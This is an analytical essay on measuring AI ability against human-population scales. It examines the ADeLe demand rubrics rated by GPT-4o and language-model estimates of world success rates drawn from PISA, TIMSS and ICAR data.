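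Zhou and colleagues give doubling a different meaning, repeated by Romero and colleagues, in which the log-odds of success halve when the demand doubles. This can't be true of the curves they fit. Suppose a system's log-odds of success are 2 at level 3, which is a success rate of 88%. Halving gives 1 at level 6 (73%) and 0.5 at level 12 (62%). The success rate would never fall to 50%, so the system would have no ability level. On an S-shaped logistic curve, each extra level subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds, which pass through zero at the ability level. A rule that halved the odds, without the logarithm, would be coherent, but it would produce a different curve from the one in the paper. Under that rule, a system with an ability level of 4 would have odds of 2 to 1 at level 2, 1 to 1 at level 4 and 1 to 2 at level 8.

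Annotators choose whole numbers from 0 to 5, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics only put cases in order. They reply that researchers commonly treat five or more ordered categories as an interval or ratio scale. That may be good enough for computing averages, but adding categories doesn't make the steps equal or give the scale a true zero.

The measurement theorists' objection is more basic. Stevens held that a ratio scale requires an operation for checking that two ratios are equal. This is easy for length, since two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. Nobody has an equivalent way to join two pieces of reasoning at level 2 into one at level 4. The psychologist Joel Michell, whose 1999 history of measurement in psychology Zhou and colleagues cite, criticised Stevens for being too lenient. He argued that whether an attribute such as ability has a quantitative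 structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists had mostly assumed such a structure instead of testing for it. Zhou and colleagues considered one partial test, which was to generate problems with more and more reasoning steps and see whether the levels rise accordingly. They decided against it because each series of problems would have its own unit and would not be general enough.

Romero and colleagues defend their scales by pointing to physics, where units also began as conventions. The metre, for example, was originally defined as 10^−7 of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. (They give the fraction as 10^−5, but the error doesn't affect their argument.) They also answer the charge that it is circular to build a scale from people and then measure people with it. They write that we could take the average human foot as a unit and then measure both feet and other objects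 with it. This is a fair answer, and it shows that an arbitrary unit need not be a bad one.

The choice of population matters more than the choice of a unit of length, because it can change which of two items is harder, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two rods is longer. Suppose that 80% of adults in England can answer a question about cricket and 60% can answer one in arithmetic, while in the world as a whole the shares are 20% and 40%. The arithmetic question is then harder for England, at level 0.22 against 0.10, but the cricket question is harder for the world, at 0.70 against 0.40. Length also differs in that people could already compare it without a unit, by laying objects side by side.

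Romero and colleagues also mention temperature, which is a better precedent for them. Thermometers were useful for more than a century before Kelvin proposed an absolute scale in 1848, and ability levels could likewise be useful without meaningful ratios. It is meaningful to say that one person in a thousand can answer a question if the underlying estimate is sound, but neither group has provided the evidence needed to say that one system reasons twice as well as another.

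### Where human-level begins and ends

Romero and colleagues say that their scales make "below-human", "human-level" and "above-human" precise, but they give no cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* glossary defines superhuman performance as exceeding "the average or even the best" human performance on a task. With L = −log_10(p), the median person is at 0.3 and the best person alive is at about 9.9, so this definition would allow the superhuman threshold to be almost anywhere on the scale.

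The levels allow exact definitions. The table gives some candidate boundaries, again assuming that people succeed on everything up to their own level.

| Boundary | Share of people at or above it | −log_10(p) | √B formula, B = 10 | Log-odds, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the middle 80% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.95 |
| Median | 50% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top of the middle 80% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
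| One person in a thousand | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Best person alive | 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

A single cut at the median would leave no band for human-level systems. Using the middle 80% of people as the band is closer to ordinary speech, because it counts what most people can do as human-level. The band's upper boundary, level 1, is usable, but its lower boundary, level 0.05, is far too close to zero to detect with whole-number ratings. Success rates avoid this problem if a system is defined as below-human in an ability when it fails more than half of the items that 90% of people answer correctly. Someone worried about dangerous expertise might prefer to call a system above-human only when it passes the level reached by one person in a thousand, or by the best specialist.

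A report should also state the required success rate. A system's ability level is the item level at which it succeeds half the time, which is too low a rate for work that has to be right. If the log-odds of success fall by one with each level, as in the simplest version of item response theory, requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the system's level by about 1.4. For B = 10, the share of people who can answer items at the lower level is 24 times as large.

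These choices can change whether a model is classed as above-human. Suppose that "above-human" means exceeding the level that one person in 10,000 reaches. With L = −log_10(p), the boundary is 4.0, and Llama's level of 4.3 in the natural sciences is above it. With the √B formula, the boundary is 4.5, and the same answers put Llama below it.

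## Rating the difficulty of items that no human sample has answered

Llama's level of 4.3 depends on the demand level of every item it answered. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o assigned those levels by rating each item against a written rubric, so nobody had to recruit people to try the items first. If such ratings are sound, a scale can cover any benchmark of written questions.

### What the rubrics describe

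Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven describe general abilities, including logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five describe knowledge, with one each for the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and one for everyday facts such as local traditions. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, describe features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is high when an item is unlikely to have appeared online or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need. For example, if an item consists of ten simple additions and all ten answers must be right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such items.

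Each rubric defines what it measures, describes each of the six levels and gives three example items per level. Zhou and colleagues define logical reasoning as the ability to "match and apply rules, procedures, algorithms or systematic steps to premises". On this rubric, GPT-4o put a question about a population at level 1 and a medical question about a 58-year-old man at level 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for a puzzle about five groups. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.)

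Every item gets a separate rating on each rubric. The medical question is at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

### Choosing and rating the items

Most of the items come from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. Zhou and colleagues kept benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. Each item also needed an objective answer that a language model could check, and multiple-choice items needed at least four options. They took up to 500 items from each task, for a total of 21,996.

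They then asked GPT-4o to look for faulty items and removed the 16% that it rated worst for a wrong answer key, subjectivity or ambiguity. One researcher reviewed 50 of the items whose key GPT-4o had flagged as wrong. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell on 62%. The team later dropped about another 12% because two language models did not reach the same clear verdict on GPT-4o's answers. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

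GPT-4o rated one item against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before choosing a level. It gave each item 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944.

The battery reflects what AI researchers were publishing at the time, so its coverage is uneven. Nearly a fifth of the items (3,102) come from one collection of questions about dates and the order of events. The 75% rule also excluded the easiest benchmarks, which leaves few items for measuring a system near or below the human median.

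### How closely people and GPT-4o agreed

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each rubric, or 900 in all, with at least three at every level. Five of the paper's authors rated the items, with three raters per item. They first worked alone, then met and discussed every item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels until they agreed. They settled the other items by majority vote.

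They measured agreement with the r_WG index, which equals 1 minus the variance of the ratings divided by the variance expected if raters picked levels at random (about 2.9 for six levels). Identical ratings score 1, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting. Agreement between their final consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

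An average of 0.86 is compatible with many small disagreements. Two raters who were always one level apart would have a variance of 0.5 and score 0.83. Raters who matched on four items in five and were two levels apart on the fifth would score 0.86. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, in the supplement to the *Nature* version, shows most pairs of ratings at the same level or close to it. This is good enough to sort items into easy, medium and hard, but it is less reassuring for a scale on which each level means a tenfold drop in the share of people who succeed.

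The raters also had to judge items outside their own fields. Human agreement was lowest for the social sciences (0.70) and the applied sciences (0.73), which include law and medicine. Zhou and colleagues attributed the disagreements to gaps in knowledge, cultural differences, unfamiliar English terms and tiredness. Rating 50 items on one rubric took 30 to 60 minutes, so each item got about a minute. Raters can correct a misread word through discussion, but five computer scientists and psychologists can't work out that way how many lawyers would know a rule of civil procedure. In a better test, specialists who had no part in writing the rubrics would rate items in their own subjects.

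The choice of language model seems to matter less. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 against the human consensus, and a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.74.

### From ratings to an ability level

A system's level on an ability comes from the items that demand that ability at least as much as any other. The population question, for instance, is rated 2 for identifying relevant information and lower for everything else, so it counts towards that ability at level 2. The medical question is rated 5 for applied sciences and lower for everything else, so it counts only towards applied sciences, even though it also needs a good deal of reasoning.

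The S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fit to the success rates is the logistic function

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m))),

where x is the demand level, m is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. Each level has equal weight in the fit, however many items it has, unless it has fewer than 100. The researchers also add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it half of the total weight.

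The artificial point, which assumes zero success at level 20, makes little difference when a system's success drops sharply between levels 1 and 5. It matters much more when a system still answers most level-5 items correctly, because the data then show only that its ability level is above 5, and the exact figure depends on the assumed zero and the shape of the curve. Some of the 15 models in the study, including OpenAI's o1, already had levels above 5.

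Zhou and colleagues report ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, (1/k) · ln(1 + e^(km)), rather than as m. The area almost equals m when the curve starts near 100%, but exceeds it substantially for weak systems with shallow curves. If m is 1 and k is 0.5, the system answers 62% of level-0 items and half of level-1 items, but its ability level is 1.9 when calculated from the area. With L = −log_10(p), one person in ten can answer a level-1 item and only about one in ninety can answer an item at level 1.9. The area can't be negative, which is an advantage, but reports that compare systems with people should include m as well.

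### Predicting success on unseen items

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which items a model would answer correctly, because agreement between raters doesn't show that the ratings are useful. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability rating. They tested each forest on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training.

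The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random item that the model answered correctly than to a random item that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand ratings plus unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
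| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical summaries of the item's words (embeddings) | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The figures for the fine-tuned Llama and the embeddings come from the preprint, and the others come from Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* supplement. All are averages weighted toward the more accurate models. Two captions in the supplement swap new tasks and new benchmarks, so the table follows the order in the preprint.

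The demand ratings were better predictors of success than the alternatives on unfamiliar material. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama did just as well, probably because it could learn the style of each benchmark. That knowledge was less useful on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities from the demand ratings differed from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by only about four percentage points on average.

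The single difficulty rating, for which GPT-4o rated each question from 1 to 5, is a tougher comparison. It scored 0.699 on new benchmarks, so all 18 rubrics and the unguessability rating together added less than 0.05. For two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the single rating did slightly better than the rubrics had in the preprint (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703). Much of what carries over to a new benchmark therefore seems to be a general sense of difficulty. Unlike the single rating, though, the rubrics can suggest why a model fails.

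Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a general-audience summary of the research, reports that predictions on new tasks are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC for GPT-4o, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions were right. For example, o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success for it would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

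GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models under test, so its ratings might reflect its own weaknesses. Two results with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater count against this: predictions were nearly as accurate (0.739 on new benchmarks), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on items where its rating differed from the human consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across rubrics. With about 50 items per rubric, about one of the 18 rubrics should exceed 0.28 in either direction by chance, and five did. The near-zero average is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because positive and negative correlations cancel out.

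### Whether the same items are hard for people and models

Researchers had reason to doubt that an item's difficulty for humans would predict its difficulty for models. In 2024 several members of the team published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. Zhou and colleagues cite it, along with other work, for the observation that models can solve very hard college mathematics and still fail at basic arithmetic. They also mention an earlier test in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 could do.

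In the ADeLe battery, models usually failed more often as the rated demand rose. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at items on which a given demand was the greatest, success fell as that demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. Success did not fall with demand for spatial reasoning, and the correlation was weak for social sciences, everyday knowledge and understanding other minds. The battery has few demanding items of these kinds, so the weak results may reflect the selection of items more than the rubrics.

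Items on a human-referenced scale can differ in difficulty between people and models. If a model easily answers questions that only one person in a thousand can answer, it is above human level on those questions, which is what the scale is meant to show. But the scale works only if the model's success falls at some point as the demand rises. A pocket calculator, for instance, multiplies eight-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. Its curve would be flat across levels that people find increasingly hard, so its ability level would depend almost entirely on the artificial point at level 20.

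The scale also needs the ratings to match how hard the items are for people, and none of these experiments tested that. The five human raters judged how much each item demanded but did not measure how many people could answer it, and the prediction tests used only language models' answers. High scores on both show that the ratings are fairly consistent and help predict language models' answers, but they do not establish a world success rate.

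Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Under their education-based rule, one person in a thousand could answer a level-4 item. But psychologists designed this test for young children, and most adults find it easy. Either the example is at the wrong level or the levels of this rubric don't follow the population rule.

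### When an item needs several abilities

Few items test only one ability. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Across the battery, the ratings for learning and abstraction correlate strongly with those for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking, so it is hard to tell which weakness caused a failure.

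The filter for dominant demands helps, but it keeps items on which two demands tie for the highest level, which is a problem for systems with uneven profiles. Suppose a system reasons very well but knows little. It solves 90% of level-3 reasoning items that need no special knowledge, but only 25% of those that also need level-3 knowledge. If the battery has equal numbers of both, the system's success rate for reasoning at level 3 is 57.5%. Replacing the mixed items with pure ones would raise the rate to 90% without any change in the system. An ability level can therefore change with the mix of demands, although adding copies of existing items does not affect it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the demands are correlated in the battery.

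Abilities can also make up for one another. Someone who has forgotten a formula may be able to derive it, but they can't derive the name of a drug. A single curve for each ability can't distinguish these cases. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success with a formula that turns the gap between each ability level and the corresponding demand into a probability, adds a term for guessing and averages the results. They compared three kinds of average, but the AUROCs of 0.738, 0.741 and 0.757 were too close to show how much one ability makes up for another.

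Averaging can also hide a weakness that makes failure likely. Suppose, ignoring the guessing term, that a system has a 95% chance of meeting each of 17 demands but falls three levels short on the eighteenth, where its chance is 5%. The best of the three formulas would predict an 84% chance of success. If the item can't be solved without the missing ability, the true chance is at most 5%. The random forest can learn that some shortfalls are decisive, which may be one reason its AUROC on familiar tasks was higher, at 0.838.

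### Which kinds of benchmark the ratings can cover

The ratings are best supported for text questions with a single correct answer, such as exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about a passage. A language model can rate a new benchmark of such questions without anyone collecting human answers. Coverage is thinner for some abilities, though. The curves for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 items, and the battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. For harder benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

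To rate items that include images, researchers would need a rubric for visual demands, a model that could apply it to the pictures, and another agreement study. Zhou and colleagues dropped visual and auditory processing from their initial set of abilities because their items were all text. The question "How many birds are there?" is easy to read, but the answer may depend on a blurred photograph of birds behind leaves. A rater that saw only the question would miss the main source of difficulty. Microsoft describes image-based and robotic systems as possible extensions of ADeLe, but the published tests cover neither.

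Agent tasks, in which a system takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, are harder still to rate. The instruction to book the cheapest train ticket is short, but its difficulty depends on the website, on any errors along the way and on whether the agent can recover from them. A system can also fail a long task even if it finds each step easy. If one failed step ruins the result, a system that completes 99% of steps will finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. The volume rubric captures some of this, but it measures the time a competent person would need, and a person may be much better than an agent at noticing and correcting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues say their battery has only a modest number of benchmarks that explore agent-like behaviour. Their ratings should not be used to claim human-level performance on agent tasks until someone has tested the ratings on such tasks.

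Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that required long answers or had several valid ones, because they needed to mark every answer right or wrong. GPT-4o could still rate the demands of such a task, such as writing a letter of complaint, but the share of people who succeed depends on the standard the letter has to meet. If 60% of people could satisfy a lenient judge and 5% could satisfy a strict one, the same task would be at level 0.2 or level 1.3 on the scale L = −log_10(p). To rate open-ended work, the rater would therefore need the marking standard along with the task, and the same standard would have to apply to people and AI systems.

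## Estimating the world's success rate from existing human tests

None of the human tests used by Romero and colleagues sampled the whole world, so their world success rates depend on how well language models can estimate everyone else's results.

### Who took the tests

The researchers used five sources and kept only items that people can solve without a picture.

| Source | Who took it | Items used |
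|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international test of how teenagers apply school subjects | 400,000 to 450,000 students aged 15 or 16 in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science | National samples of pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14, in 2003 and 2011 | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests | About 97,000 people in one study and 145,000 in another, plus small Chinese and German samples | 25 |
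| UK Biobank's reasoning test | 168,415 British adults aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, from the 2024 *Nature* paper on larger and more instructable models | 189 residents of the US and UK aged 19–78 | 401 |

The PISA data probably come from the 2006 survey. Romero and colleagues date them to 2009, but the technical report they cite, published in 2009, covers the 2006 survey.

PISA and TIMSS have the best samples. In TIMSS 2011, organisers typically chose about 150 schools at random in each country and tested about 4,000 of their students, according to *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024). But both tests cover only children in school. The first ICAR study included people from 199 countries, but about three-quarters lived in the United States, most were students and their average age was 26. UK Biobank gave people two minutes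 to answer 13 questions, so a low success rate on a late question may be partly due to people running out of time.

Half of the roughly 800 items come from ReliabilityBench, which had by far the fewest participants. The five sources tested no small children and almost no adults who never went to school.

### What the model has to estimate

One PISA item shows a man's footprints and gives the formula n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. Bernard's steps are 0.80 metres long, and students have to calculate his walking speed in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour. The formula gives 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps per minute, so he walks 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour. In the PISA sample, 19% answered correctly.

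The researchers' prompt describes the survey and its students, presents the item and states the 19% success rate. The model then has to estimate the item's world success rate, meaning the rate for a randomly sampled person in 2025, and end its answer with a percentage. The prompt lists factors to consider, including age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline.

Young children can't do the algebra and many adults have forgotten it, which lowers the world rate, but some adults use formulas at work and would do better than a 15-year-old. With L = −log_10(p), the PISA rate of 19% puts the item at level 0.7. A world estimate of 10% would move it to level 1.0, and 5% would move it to 1.3. The tested students represented about 20 million 15-year-olds, or one in 400 of the people now alive, so the world estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about everyone else.

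Romero and colleagues put such questions to GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 3. They wrote 27 versions of each prompt, with the same facts in different words or a different order, to see whether the wording affected the answers.

### Predicting a whole sample from one of its parts

Nobody knows the world's success rate on any of these items, so the researchers tested the models on groups whose overall success rate they did know. For example, they gave a model the success rate of the women who took an ICAR item and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the item. Other subgroups were younger people, older people, or students from a single country.

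The total that the model has to predict includes the subgroup, so the task is easier when the subgroup is large. If the subgroup is a share w of the sample, its rate differs from the total by (1 − w) times the gap between the subgroup and everyone else. Women made up 66% of the first ICAR sample. If 60% of women and 70% of the others answered an item correctly, the total would be 63.4%, and repeating the women's rate would miss it by 3.4 percentage points. A single country in TIMSS contributes perhaps one-fiftieth of the students, so repeating its rate would miss the total by nearly the full gap between that country and the rest.

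The table shows each model's average error in percentage points and the correlation between its predictions and the true totals. In the last row, the prediction is the subgroup's own rate. Romero and colleagues give no such row for PISA.

| Predictor | ICAR error | ICAR correlation | PISA error | PISA correlation | TIMSS error | TIMSS correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 3.0 | 0.98 | 8.7 | 0.83 | 12.4 | 0.64 |
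| Llama 4 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 11.2 | 0.78 | 16.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 11.1 | 0.79 | 15.4 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 | 11.1 | 0.76 | 12.1 | 0.71 |
| Grok 3 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.82 | 15.4 | 0.53 |
| Subgroup's rate, unadjusted | 6.8 | 0.95 | – | – | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, every model had a smaller error than the unadjusted rate, and the best more than halved it. On TIMSS, the best model's error was only 0.8 points smaller than that of the country's unadjusted rate, and three of the five models had larger errors. All five also had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates. The researchers attribute the weaker TIMSS results to its more varied content and to differences between countries, and they expect better models and training data to close the gap. The overlap between subgroup and total probably also helped on ICAR, and an estimate for the whole world would have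 even less overlap than one for TIMSS.

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Romero and colleagues calculated the error and correlation of the unadjusted rates separately for each of seven ICAR subgroups and averaged the results. They did the same for 87 countries in TIMSS. The model rows list thousands of predictions, such as 4,689 for DeepSeek on TIMSS, which suggests that the researchers pooled the predictions before calculating the error and correlation.

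Pooling has little effect on the average error if the groups have similar numbers of items, but it can change the correlation a lot. Suppose three items have overall success rates of 60%, 40% and 20%. Students in one country score 20 points higher on each item, and students in another score 20 points lower. Each country's rates correlate perfectly with the overall rates, but the correlation for all six pairs together is only 0.63. Pooling could therefore explain some of the models' shortfall on TIMSS.

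The rows may not cover the same data either. With 27 wordings for each pair of subgroup and item, DeepSeek's 3,124 ICAR predictions would cover about 116 pairs, but the unadjusted rates cover 232. For TIMSS, the data description mentions 30 countries, while the unadjusted results cover 87. No single round had that many, so the 87 probably count some countries more than once, for different years or ages. These discrepancies are unlikely to explain the whole improvement on ICAR, but they could easily explain 0.8 points on TIMSS.

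### Where the predictions failed

Romero and colleagues also examined the TIMSS predictions country by country and used a clustering algorithm to divide the countries into two groups. In one group, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the predictions were almost useless for identifying which items were harder. The average errors were similar, at 13.8 and 15.1 points.

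These correlations are more comparable to the unadjusted figure of 0.83, which is also an average over countries. Even the more successful group falls well below it. Few countries can have had an unadjusted correlation near zero if the average was 0.83, so the model's adjustment probably made the order of the items less accurate in much of the second group.

The researchers interpret the split as a measure of "cultural distance", since the model did best on countries that resemble its training data, and they consider this evidence that the method fails predictably. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare the correlations with any separate measure of culture. A clustering algorithm set to produce two groups will produce two even if there is no natural boundary, and Finland, Singapore and Morocco have little in common apart from the poor predictions. School curricula could explain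 some of the differences, as the researchers suggest for Singapore, Korea and Finland.

Whatever its cause, this pattern is a problem for a world estimate because the five English-speaking countries in the first group contain only about one in twenty of the world's people.

### Why a known sample can't confirm a world estimate

The ICAR result shows that a model can estimate how a group of mostly young, mostly American test-takers did when given the results of some members. Even a model that predicted every ICAR total perfectly could be badly wrong about people outside the sample, such as a retired farmer in Ethiopia, because their answers don't enter the totals.

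Suppose two models both predict that 19% of PISA students would solve the walking-speed item. One assumes that most adults remember enough algebra and estimates a world rate of 12%. The other assumes that most have forgotten it and estimates 4%. The test can't distinguish between them, although their estimates put the item at levels 0.9 and 1.4.

Romero and colleagues deliberately predicted a whole group's results from part of that group. A harder test would predict one group's results from those of another group with no members in common, such as Indonesian pupils' results from Irish pupils' results. It would still cover only populations that someone has tested, but it would come closer to what a world estimate requires.

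The paper also reports "calibration" errors for the world estimates, but these don't supply the missing validation. They compare the estimated world rate with the rate among the people who took the test, and the two should differ if the test-takers are not representative of the world. A model that gave the test-takers' rate as its world estimate would have a calibration error of zero.

The researchers nevertheless treat small gaps as accuracy. They credit DeepSeek with good accuracy on TIMSS, where its estimates were 8.8 points from the observed rates, and conclude that the other models failed to calibrate reliably. The gaps measure only how far each model moved the success rate from the observed one, and that distance varies widely between models.

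| Test | Smallest average gap between world estimate and test-takers | Largest average gap |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 16.6 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 33.6 points (Grok 3) |
| PISA | 13.2 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 33.3 points (GPT-4.1) |
| TIMSS | 8.8 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 44.5 points (Llama 4 and GPT-4.1) |
| UK Biobank | 18.4 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 41.2 points (Grok 3) |
| ReliabilityBench | 10.3 points (GPT-4.1) | 27.9 points (Llama 4) |

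The TIMSS row depends on only 57 predictions per model. On ReliabilityBench, GPT-4.1 made about 10,900 predictions and the other models about 8,100, so the models may not have all rated the same questions.

Suppose half of the students solved a PISA item. If each model lowered that rate by its average gap, DeepSeek would estimate that 37% of the world could solve the item and GPT-4.1 would estimate 17%, which correspond to levels of 0.4 and 0.8 on the scale. No existing data can show which estimate is closer to the truth, and averaging them would only hide the disagreement.

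### How survey researchers and testers adjust a sample

Survey researchers face a similar problem when their sample doesn't match the population. Their standard remedy, post-stratification, divides people into groups, finds each group's success rate and weights it by the group's share of the population:

p_population = Σ (share of group g) × (success rate of group g).

Suppose 60% of people under 40 and 40% of older people can answer an item. A sample in which 80% of people are under 40 would give a success rate of 56%. If the population is evenly split, the corrected rate is 50%.

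The method needs someone from every group. If the sample includes nobody without schooling, for example, that group has no success rate to weight. Multilevel regression and post-stratification partly solves this by using a statistical model to estimate small groups' results from those of similar groups. In the abstract of a talk at Keio University, Romero calls his team's validation analogous to this method.

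The language model replaces the regression, but the procedure lacks most of the steps that make the conventional one checkable. The researchers don't ask for a success rate for each group or use census figures as weights. The model returns a single percentage with a short rationale, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is based on too many schoolchildren or too few. The 27 wordings measure how much the answer depends on phrasing, but not how uncertain the estimate should be for people about whom the model has little information. The researchers could ask for separate estimates for groups such as adults over 60 with primary schooling and do the weighting themselves. Anyone could then test a few of those estimates against real people's results.

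Statisticians also have methods for estimating results in places with little data. *Small area estimation using multiple imputation in three-parameter logistic models* (2022) estimates countries' average scores on PISA 2015 from nine variables, including national income, spending per student and the share of schools with drinking water. The method also uses PISA's own estimates and their margins of error. Such a method would be a harder baseline for a language model to beat than the unadjusted rate but, like that rate, it gives no information about adults who were never tested.

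Educational testers use equating to compare scores from different tests. They give both tests to the same people or to equivalent random samples, or they include some of the same items in both. If a group finds the shared items easy but the rest of its test hard, the difference comes from the test, not the group. Inspired by equating, Romero and colleagues want their mappings to play a similar role between tests such as ICAR and TIMSS. But ICAR's mostly adult volunteers and the TIMSS schoolchildren are neither the same people nor equivalent samples, and the procedure uses no shared items. The language model's estimates about the world population are the only connection between the two tests. An error in those estimates would shift one test relative to the other, and nothing in the data would show it.

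### How well language models judge what people find hard

The prompt gave the models in this study a real success rate to start from. In other studies, models judged difficulty from the item alone, and the results suggest that much of the high correlation on ICAR comes from having that rate.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models items with their correct answers and had them estimate how hard students had found each one. The items came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT (a US college admission test). The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulties. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. Most advanced models overestimated the students.

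The models also agreed with one another more than with the students, so similar world success rates from several models would be only weak evidence that the rates were right.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) found even weaker results when they asked models directly for the percentage of students who would answer correctly. They used 631 mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests representative samples of American students. The correlations between the models' estimates and the real success rates ranged from about −0.14 to 0.14, and those for GPT-4o from 0.01 to 0.15.

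Simulating a class worked much better. A model answered each question in the role of 300 students, of whom 25% had very weak skills, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. For a single model, the share of correct answers correlated with the real success rates at up to 0.78. Combining three models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school grades tested.

The simulation resembles post-stratification, since the researchers set the proportions of each group to resemble American students and the model generates each group's answers. Nobody knows the right proportions for the world. The study also reports correlations, which would stay the same if every estimate were 20 points too high, whereas estimates of the world's success rate must be accurate in level as well as order. Details of the prompt also affected the results. In a simulated class of 50, giving the students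 different first names raised the correlation for the youngest grade from 0.62 to 0.72, and Acquaye and colleagues could not determine why.

Weaker models often made better simulated students, because strong models rarely give wrong answers, even when told to. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Newer models have the same problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared the scores of simulated and real students, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The measure was 0.006 for real students held back from the comparison group and between 0.63 and 0.77 for leading models. Random guessing, at 0.52, was closer to the real students than any of those models. Using larger models, such as GPT-5.4, raised average accuracy towards 98% and made the match worse.

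In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, from 1 to 10. This is the closest test of whether models can adjust for a population. The models' ratings had rank correlations of at most 0.37 with the official difficulties, and all ten models underestimated the difficulty. Predicting the average difficulty for every question gave a smaller typical error than any model's best result.

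They then told four of the models that the students came from Brazil, China, the Dominican Republic, Finland, Hungary, Luxembourg or the Philippines. Finland and the Dominican Republic are far apart in PISA, so the same exam should be much harder for Dominican students than for Finnish ones. But the country changed the average rating by only about 0.35 points, and the changes mostly didn't follow the PISA rankings. Llama 3 was the exception, with a correlation of 0.93 between a country's PISA rank and how much the model underestimated the difficulty. But if rank 1 is the best country, as usual, Llama 3 wrongly rated the exam as easier for students in weaker countries.

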